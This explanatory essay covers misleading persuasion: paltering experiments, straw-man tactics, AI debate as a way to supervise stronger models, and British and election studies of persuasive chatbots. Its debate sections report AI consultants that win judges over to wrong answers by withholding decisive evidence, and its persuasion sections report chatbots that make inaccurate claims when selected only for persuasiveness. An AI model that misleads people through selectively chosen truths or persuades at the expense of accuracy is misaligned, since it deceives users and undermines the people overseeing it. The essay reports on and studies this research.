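These survey figures need some caution. Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors, and other researchers have questioned data in several of her papers. Her co-authors on many papers then reported who had handled which data. According to *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors web page about the paltering paper, three of the other four authors say that Gino helped collect data for the survey of executives but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth does not know. Todd Rogers, the lead author, has posted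 the survey data online.

In the first of the main experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half of the participants could either admit the faults or lie that there had never been any. The other half could either admit the faults or palter by replying, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather. Admitting the faults gave them a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, lying an 80% chance and paltering a 60% chance. Of the participants who could lie, 55% did, compared with 71% who paltered when they had that option, even though paltering gave a lower chance of the bonus than lying. Participants were apparently more willing to mislead the buyer when they could do it without saying anything false.

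Another experiment tested how well paltering works face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of land that was worth far more for commercial building than for housing. The buyer, who worked for the researchers, planned to build commercially. When the owner asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or gave the true but misleading answer, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards, 92% of the owners who heard the truth believed the buyer would build commercially, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. On average, owners were willing to accept $53.64 million after the truth, $46.46 million after the palter and $45.23 million after the lie. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant.

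Before the researchers revealed the buyer's plans, the owners trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Once they knew the plans, their trust in the liars and palterers fell sharply. On a scale from 1 (very dishonest) to 7 (very honest), they rated truthful buyers 5.99, palterers 2.98 and liars 2.32.

People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge it less harshly than the people they mislead do. In an online negotiation between 98 pairs of participants, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they misled gave them 2.8. A separate study asked 258 people to judge one misleading reply about a used car. Those who imagined sending it rated the seller's ethics at 3.42 out of 7, and those who imagined receiving it gave 2.49. Rogers and colleagues explain that speakers focus on whether their words were true, while targets focus on the false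 impression they were left with.

A fact-checker who goes through a text sentence by sentence judges it as the speaker would. A palter passes that check, and so does a text whose sentences are all true but badly selected. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation, also doesn't measure whether those claims together give an honest picture. To find a palter, a checker has to ask what a reader would conclude from the text and whether that conclusion is true.

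The online negotiation also showed that paltering can backfire. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made about $1.6 million more than buyers told to be honest. But 15% of negotiations by buyers told to palter failed, compared with 2% of those by buyers told to be honest, and the gain disappeared when the failed negotiations were included. A campaign faces less of this risk because voters don't have to agree a price with it, and no researcher tells them afterwards that it misled them.

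In a final experiment, participants again imagined selling a faulty car. They judged their own palter more harshly if the buyer had asked directly about the engine (2.74 out of 7) than if they had offered it unprompted (3.41). This result is relevant to chatbots because a user, unlike the reader of a leaflet, can ask whether there is more to the story. If the chatbot replies with another carefully chosen truth, it misleads the user on the point she was trying to check.

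### Attacks on an opponent

Arguments against an opponent can mislead in the same ways, and can also change how people treat what the opponent says next. A personal attack is an argument against someone's character or motives, and its relevance depends on what the audience has to decide. Suppose a candidate for city treasurer once went to prison for embezzlement. Her conviction is a good reason not to give her the job, but it is no reason to reject her calculation that a new stadium would lose money, because anyone can check the figures. But if she says she has seen secret accounts and asks people to take her word for it, her conviction is relevant.

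The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton held that personal attacks are not always fallacies. A lawyer may question whether a witness is honest, since the jury has to decide whether to believe him. It is a fallacy to use someone's character to dismiss an argument that does not depend on it. Attacks on motives work in much the same way. If a construction company paid for a study in favour of a stadium, people should check the study carefully, but the payment does not show that the study's conclusions are wrong.

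Personal attacks are relevant more often in elections than in policy disputes, because voters are choosing a person. But a relevant attack can still mislead. If the bus company had really bought Reed's vote, every voter should have known about it, which is why the insinuation does so much damage when it is unfounded.

Some attacks, known as poisoning the well, give people a reason to ignore everything the target says. An opposing speaker can normally correct a one-sided case by presenting the missing evidence. But if the mayor's opponent has convinced the voter that the mayor's campaign lies about everything, the voter will dismiss the six favourable pieces of evidence and stay at 6%.

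A straw man has a similar effect. Listeners hear a distorted version of the other side's position and a convincing reply to it, and may think they have heard both sides. *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (2011), by the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, distinguishes the straw man from two related tactics, the hollow man and the weak man. Suppose a tenants' group wants to limit rent increases to 3% a year. A critic who says the group wants to abolish private property is attacking a straw man. If he replies to unnamed people who supposedly want landlords in prison, and nobody has suggested this, he is attacking a hollow man. A weak man is a real opponent with a poor argument, whom the critic treats as typical of the whole side.

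The weak man is the hardest of these to catch by checking facts. Imagine that 5,000 people send the council comments in favour of the limit, and 1% of them say landlords deserve to go bankrupt. The critic then has 50 genuine quotations, more than enough for a leaflet. Finding them used to mean reading thousands of comments, but a language model can do this quickly. Each quotation is accurate, and the false impression comes from leaving out the other 4,950 comments. Replying to a weak argument is fair if many people believe it or someone powerful is acting on it, as long as the critic also says how common the view is and answers the group's better arguments.

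### When one-sidedness becomes bias

In *One-Sided Arguments* (1999), Walton says that whether it is wrong to argue only one side depends on the kind of conversation people are having. It is fine in a trial or a pay negotiation, but people weighing up a question together owe each other some openness to opposing arguments. Someone who pushes one side in such a discussion, and won't concede even a good point, is biased in a way that damages it.

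This gives a more precise reason to treat a party's chatbot differently from a general assistant. A voter who asks the party's chatbot for the party's case against a stadium is asking for advocacy. If she then asks whether the stadium would have any benefits, she has arguably started a different kind of conversation, in which she wants help weighing the question. If the chatbot follows its instructions and gives her only more objections, it is now biased in Walton's sense, even though its label and arguments are the same as before.

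People can disagree about which kind of conversation they are in. The party could say that everything its chatbot writes is campaigning, just like everything on its leaflets. But a voter who has spent half an hour getting helpful answers from the chatbot about polling stations and bus times may have stopped thinking of it as a campaigner.

### Whether it pays to mention the other side

Experiments suggest that one-sided messages, which leave out opposing arguments, are less persuasive than two-sided messages that refute those arguments, but more persuasive than two-sided messages that mention them without a reply. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found this order in a comparison that used 17 different messages. The order matched an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by Sally Jackson and Mike Allen.

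Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999. It covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to the blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided ones. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones and not significantly more credible. In advertising, adding a refutation made no significant difference, though few studies had tested it. These are averages, and differences between forms of message tend to be small and to vary from case to case, so a one-sided text can still be more persuasive to a particular audience.

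The results give campaigns a practical reason to mention the other side, but not to represent it fairly. A speaker who chooses which objections to answer can pick the weakest. The mayor's opponent could mention two of the six favourable pieces, explain them away, and say nothing about the other four. The voter would then have less reason to suspect anything was missing than if the opponent had mentioned none.

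## AI debaters with and without an opponent

An opponent can raise objections that a speaker would rather skip, which is why courts and debating clubs have a speaker on each side. Researchers have been testing whether this also works when the speakers are AI systems.

### IBM's Project Debater

IBM started work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to debate a champion live. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Unlike today's chatbots, it assembled its speeches largely from sentences that people had already written.

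Before any debate, the software split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them. Once it received a motion, it had 15 minutes to prepare. It retrieved sentences likely to contain a claim or evidence, ranked them, and classified each as for or against the motion. It also had a stock of general arguments that people had written or edited. For example, if the motion was to ban something, it could use the argument that bans create black markets.

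To build a speech, the system removed arguments that repeated one another, grouped the rest by meaning, and gave each group a theme such as poverty. It then filled in a template that put general arguments before specific ones. Over 78 test motions, about 42% of its output came from the newspapers and 27% from the general stock. Raters scored its opening speeches above those of other automatic systems and slightly below those of expert debaters. One of its most common mistakes was misjudging which side an argument supported.

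Project Debater prepared its rebuttals in advance. It collected arguments for the other side as well as its own, but used them only to predict what its opponent might say and to prepare answers. During the debate, software transcribed the opponent's speech, and the system answered any predicted claims it found in the transcript. If it had not predicted a claim, it could offer at most a stock reply triggered by a word such as "harmful".

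In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former European university debating champion, in front of about 800 people. Natarajan replied that the money could do more good elsewhere. TechTarget reported that the system cited studies on the benefits of preschool but largely failed to answer his point that governments have limited budgets. MPR News (2019) quotes a passage in which the system asked what its opponents really wanted: "Would they prefer poor people on their doorsteps". This attacked opponents' motives, which have no bearing on Natarajan's point about budgets, but he was there to reply.

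The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was whoever gained more votes. At the start, 79% supported the subsidy and 13% opposed it. By the end, according to Synced (2019), a technology news site, 30% opposed it and Natarajan had won. Only 8% had been undecided, so at least 9% of the audience switched from supporting the subsidy to opposing it. The starting vote also gave Natarajan an advantage, because Project Debater had at most 21% of the audience left to persuade and he had 87%. In a separate poll, almost 60% said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge, against 20% for Natarajan. Many people apparently learned more from Project Debater than from Natarajan but were not convinced by it.

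Project Debater had done better in 2018, when it won one debate and almost tied another, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. These results don't show how persuasive current systems are, which beat expert human persuaders in the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). A vote on preschool subsidies also can't show whether an opponent leaves people with more accurate beliefs, because researchers need questions with known answers to test that.

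### One adviser or two

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a test in which one AI argues for one answer to a judge who can ask questions but hears no opposing side. They assign the answer at random, so the AI defends the wrong one half the time. Someone who talks to a party's chatbot is in a similar position to the judge.

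In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges chose between one right and one wrong answer to difficult questions about science-fiction stories. They had not read the stories and could not guess the answers from general knowledge. The debaters had the full text and could show short extracts, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team. With human debaters, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

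When OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference between them. GPT-4 kept repeating extracts it had already shown, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. The human consultants were much better at defending wrong answers, and fooled the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they did so.

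A few months later, another experiment found that an opponent did improve judges' accuracy when models did the arguing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had the newer GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive. The questions again came from stories that the judges couldn't see. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. For model judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

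Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only model judges but tried many more kinds of question, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Beating consultancy is a fairly easy test, though, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can leave a judge worse off than having no adviser. According to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

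### What the opponent adds

Michael and colleagues reviewed the cases that human judges got wrong, as did Khan and colleagues. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge never saw the decisive evidence, which happened in 52% of the mistaken consultancies in Michael's study and 74% in Khan's. The consultant had typically shown genuine extracts that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Judges asked questions to find the missing evidence but often failed, and then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

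These judges knew that the consultant might be defending a wrong answer, so they had roughly the warning that a label on a partisan chatbot would give. Neither this warning nor seeing more evidence made up for the lack of an opponent. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better after the debates. An opponent who has read the same story knows which passage the other side left out and has good reason to quote it.

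In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software rather than the opponent caught false quotations. The program compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. When the researchers removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the debaters could use only quotations, the judges were more accurate than when they saw both quotations and arguments, so the arguments were helping the wrong side.

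Part of the benefit of debate may come from hearing a case for each answer, even if neither case is rebutted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a tougher comparison called double consultancy, which pairs two consultants who each argue for a different answer. The researchers who introduced it found it the strongest alternative to debate that they tried.

The most important result for the question of manipulation is that model judges became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Khan and colleagues compared weaker and stronger versions of both, making them stronger mainly by choosing from more drafts. Accuracy fell with stronger consultants because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

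The rule for choosing drafts was the same for debaters and consultants. It favoured whatever would persuade the judge, regardless of truth, like the reward model in the British experiments on political opinion. Klenk's test is whether a speaker cares about giving people reasons, and by that test the debaters do no better than the consultants. But in a debate, a claim that the other side can refute with a quotation is unlikely to persuade, so selecting for persuasion also selects, to some extent, for claims that survive a challenge, a check that is absent when a chatbot is alone with its user.

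### Questions on which people already have opinions

People don't have strong feelings about a science-fiction story they haven't read, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the arguments and had access to relevant sources it could cite.

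Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. People with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates but fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancies. The sceptics improved slightly more after debates than after consultancies, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

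The consultancy average combines large shifts toward both right and wrong answers. In 140 sessions, the person started with the right answer and the consultant, a chatbot that could cite real sources, argued for the wrong one. About half of these people ended up with the wrong answer. In the 83 sessions where the person was wrong and the consultant was right, three-quarters changed to the right answer, so true claims had some advantage. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, the judge went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

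In the newest study, Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers balanced each group so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies, served as both debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

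The rise after debates is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people in each of the study's five conditions, the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. Also, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

| Study | Who judged | Who argued | Accuracy after one adviser | Accuracy after a debate |
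|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The rows use different questions, so the results are mainly comparable within each row. When the judges are human and the debaters are better than GPT-4, debate has an advantage of about ten points in each case.

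### When an opponent does not help

An opponent can expose an error only if the judge can recognize it. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent an alternative version of the story, leaving the judge with one debater's word against the other's. This may partly explain the low accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where the debaters had three turns of up to 100 words and no source text with marked quotations. Political arguments often have the same problem. A voter who hears two chatbots give different figures for the cost of a stadium needs to be able to look the figure up.

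The opponent also has to be competent. The failure of the side with the right answer to use its best evidence was a factor in 46% of human judges' mistakes in the study by Michael and colleagues and 67% in the study by Khan and colleagues. A weak reply to a strong case for a falsehood may leave a listener worse off than no reply, because she thinks she has heard both sides.

Models are less dependable judges than people. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments, sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified, and could change their verdict when the same two arguments appeared in the opposite order. In the 2026 experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. But it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The false arguments reduced Gemma's accuracy to about the level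 of guessing, even though each was paired with a true argument.

Confidence may help a false argument persuade a judge. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a test in which one model defends a falsehood in forceful, emotional language and must not admit any doubt. A second model gives the correct answer in neutral terms, without trying to persuade, and a third decides between them. The first two models do not respond to each other, so the judge never learns from them why the confident answer is wrong.

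Adding more judges doesn't always help. Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic, then had panels of seven discuss the debate they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

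Even good judges may make more mistakes as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but all four methods worked less often as the gap widened.

### Whether two AI advocates cancel out

In studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, people heard an AI argue for each answer to a question of fact. On average they moved towards the truth, so the opposing arguments did not simply cancel out. About a quarter of those in the COVID-19 debates changed their answer. Small groups did better still when Carro and colleagues pooled their judgements. Simple majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards. Discussing the debate in groups did not further improve people's own answers.

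There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a policy question, such as whether to control rents. Such an experiment would need four groups of ordinary people, who would hear a chatbot argue for rent control, a chatbot argue against it, both, or neither. If the effects cancelled out, those who heard both would end with the same average opinion as those who heard neither. The effects might not cancel out if one chatbot argued better than the other, or if people gave more weight to the one they heard last. Even if the average stayed the same, opinions could become more divided, with supporters and opponents each remembering the arguments they liked.

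The COVID-19 results give only limited guidance on rent control. An opponent with good sources would probably help with factual disputes, such as whether rent control reduces the number of homes for rent. Other disputes are about how much weight to give the interests of current tenants against those of people still looking for a home. Quotations can't settle these, so a debate could make people better informed without bringing them closer to agreement.

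## Chatbots told to argue one side: what persuades and what happens to accuracy

In everyday use, a chatbot that argues for a policy has no opponent to point out what it omits. In December 2025, *Science* published the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested what makes such a chatbot persuasive and how many of its claims are accurate. At the same time, *Nature* published a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, who had chatbots argue for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Lin and David Rand worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

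### How the British experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They report 76,977 participants, but some people joined more than one experiment, so only 42,357 different people took part. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 707 political positions, which were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as health, immigration and tax.

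Most participants then talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of that position. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as dogs or printed books. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again.

Conversations moved people more than written messages did. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. In a follow-up with people from the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

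### Size, training and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive, at least when they had the same post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues took freely available models of very different sizes and trained them all the same way for ordinary conversation. Among these models, ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.8 points to the persuasive effect.

Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, size made no reliable difference to persuasiveness. The clearest example is GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in two versions they believed to be the same size. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two, but the changes added more persuasive power than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power, which they estimated at 3.2 points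 across all the models.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained some of the freely available models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, which made no significant difference. The reward model, which picks the reply expected to persuade most, added 2.3 points. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model still depended on a leading company's model. The reward model added much less to the companies' own models, about 0.6 points on average.

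Personal information made little difference, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In the later experiments, the training and the reward model could also use facts such as age, education and party. These results suggest that a chatbot can be persuasive without targeting, which Susser and colleagues included in their definition of manipulation. However, the researchers didn't give the models information about people's fears or insecurities, which would probably be more useful to a manipulator than their age.

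### Why facts did better than stories

In every persuasive conversation, the model followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The table shows how each prompt compared with the basic one, averaged over the experiments, and how many fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
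|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
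| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and tell compelling stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before giving arguments | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt did best, with a total effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the other group. Comparing the two groups directly gives a lead of 2.29 points, slightly more than the difference between those totals.

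Some theories of political psychology would not have predicted this, because they hold that people defend their own group's views and explain away facts that threaten them. Researchers have therefore studied techniques such as moral reframing, which appeal to the listener's identity and values. Deep canvassing has worked well when people do it. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that doorstep conversations could durably reduce prejudice against transgender people.

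Hackenburg and colleagues point to other research in which new information moved people's views in the direction it supported, largely regardless of where they started. Someone who has never thought much about a planning rule may have no ready answer to six facts about it. Chatbots are unusually good at this kind of argument because they can produce a relevant figure on almost any subject within seconds. The researchers suggested that this speed could make AI more persuasive than even the best human persuaders, and a different team tested that idea in 2026.

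The softer techniques may suit people better than machines. A canvasser can describe how a hospital closure affected her own mother, but a chatbot has no experiences to share. People may also see a chatbot as less able to care about what they tell it. These language models did worse with stories and moral appeals than with facts, but the results don't show that those techniques are weak in general.

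### What an extra claim adds

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation went with an opinion shift about 0.30 points larger. The number of claims also accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the finding without counting claims, by asking participants how much they felt they had learned. Prompts that scored higher on this measure were also more persuasive.

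The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, so the figure of 0.30 may partly reflect other effects of the prompts. For example, a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or keep it closer to the subject. The norms prompt is an exception to the pattern. In the third experiment, it led models to make nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. Telling people that many others support a policy is apparently less convincing than telling them what the policy would do.

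The number of claims also doesn't explain the reward model's effect well. With the reward model, the freely available models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something else in the replies that the reward model picked. These may have had better facts, clearer explanations or more flattery. They would be a good place to start looking for manipulation in these experiments, since nobody wrote down what made them persuasive.

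### How accurate the claims were

Hackenburg and colleagues used AI for most of the work of checking 466,769 claims, which would have taken years by hand. GPT-4o picked out the claims, and a version of it that could search the web scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). To test this method, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages. Their average scores correlated strongly with the AI's, at 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, however, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the method worked on other models.

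The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. This standard is generous, since a claim could be substantially wrong and still pass. Scores also varied widely between models and prompts. The next table shows the results of the third experiment. In each cell, the first figure is for the seven other prompts combined and the second is for the information prompt.

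| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims counted as accurate | Persuasive effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

When prompted for high-quality facts, every model became more persuasive but less accurate. With that prompt, more than half of the claims by xAI's Grok-3 were inaccurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive but less accurate than the older one.

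Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, about 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, compared with about 17% for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

More persuasive chatbots tend to be less accurate, but there are exceptions. Grok-3 made the most claims and got the most wrong, yet GPT-4.5 was clearly more persuasive. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points with no significant effect on persuasion, while the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Developers can therefore make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, but they are unlikely to do so if they select only for persuasion.

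Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personal data by examining the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. The chatbot made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

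### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The most persuasive chatbots made more false claims. The falsehoods may explain the extra persuasion, since an invented statistic can be made as striking as needed. But chatbots that make more false claims usually make more true ones too, and the extra persuasion could come from those.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of inaccurate claims from the effect of the total number of claims. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while another stays the same. For each combination of model, training, prompt and personal data, they calculated the average change in opinion, number of claims and number of inaccurate claims. The regression then estimated how persuasion differs between combinations that made the same number of claims but got different numbers of them wrong.

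In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with only about 0.01. If two chatbots each made 20 claims per conversation, and one got four wrong while the other got eight wrong, these estimates imply that the less accurate chatbot would move people about 1.2 points less.

The researchers ran this analysis on four sets of conversations. With the total number of claims held fixed, inaccurate claims had a clearly negative effect on the chatbot's persuasiveness in two sets. In the other two, the effect was too uncertain to tell apart from zero.

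In the first set of conversations, the estimated penalty for an inaccurate claim was 3.45 points, which is far too large to take literally. That set included some very small models, and the smallest got only about 40% of its claims right. A model like that probably argues badly in other ways too, and the regression can't separate the effect of those flaws from the effect of its errors. The same problem could affect the third experiment, in which Grok-3 made by far the most errors.

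In a more direct test, part of the second experiment, the researchers told a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and compared it with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. The version told to make things up was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so a prompt that made it lie far more often might have had a different result.

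The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of the search for persuasive material and not the reason it persuades. A plausible explanation is that a model asked for 20 facts in favour of a policy runs out of well-supported ones and hallucinates the rest. If so, a campaign gains nothing by telling its chatbot to lie, and could remove the false claims without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

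A false claim can harm people even if it doesn't change their vote. A participant who heard an invented crime figure may have believed it and repeated it to others. The researchers measured opinions about policies, so their results don't show how many false beliefs participants formed.

### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 people in the United States and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each person then talked with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversation had three rounds of messages, and the chatbot adapted its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences.

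The instructions were much fairer than a real campaign's might be. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the participant's views. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre as the candidates, and in Poland, with Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

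In the American experiment, conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of this increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate than among supporters, and larger when the chatbot talked about policies instead of personality. On a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the shift was more than ten points. People probably know less about psychedelics than about Trump, so new information can change their views more.

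Argyle (2025) concludes from both studies in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that AI is persuasive, but not extraordinarily so. An effect of two or three points is still large for an election. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point, though that is not quite the same measure. However, advertisements reach people who never asked to see them. The participants in both studies had signed up for research, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

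Lin and colleagues also looked at which of 27 persuasive tactics the chatbots used. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals, direct calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were less common and less persuasive. This agrees with the British results, although the chatbots here had been told to stick to facts, so the study was a weaker test of emotional appeals.

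Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the candidate of the right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the candidate of the left or centre. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If a model learned from text with more errors on one side of politics, telling it to be truthful would not remove them, because it has no separate record of what is true. Two campaigns could then give the same model the same instruction to be truthful, and one campaign's supporters would still hear more falsehoods than the other's.

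### What it means to be persuaded by facts

Both studies seem reassuring to anyone who worries about manipulation. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) attributes the chatbots' success to the number of claims they make rather than to skill in psychological manipulation. On this view, which fits McKenna's, the chatbots persuaded people rationally by giving them reasons, and people who heard more reasons changed their minds more.

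The experiments offer this view some support. In the third British experiment, inaccurate claims were less persuasive than accurate ones. We would expect this if people could tell to some extent which claims were sound, but not if they were impressed by anything that sounded like a fact. Personal data added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness, and the prompts that relied most on emotion or identity did no better than the basic one. People who spoke with the chatbots in the election study also knew that the chatbots were meant to persuade them.

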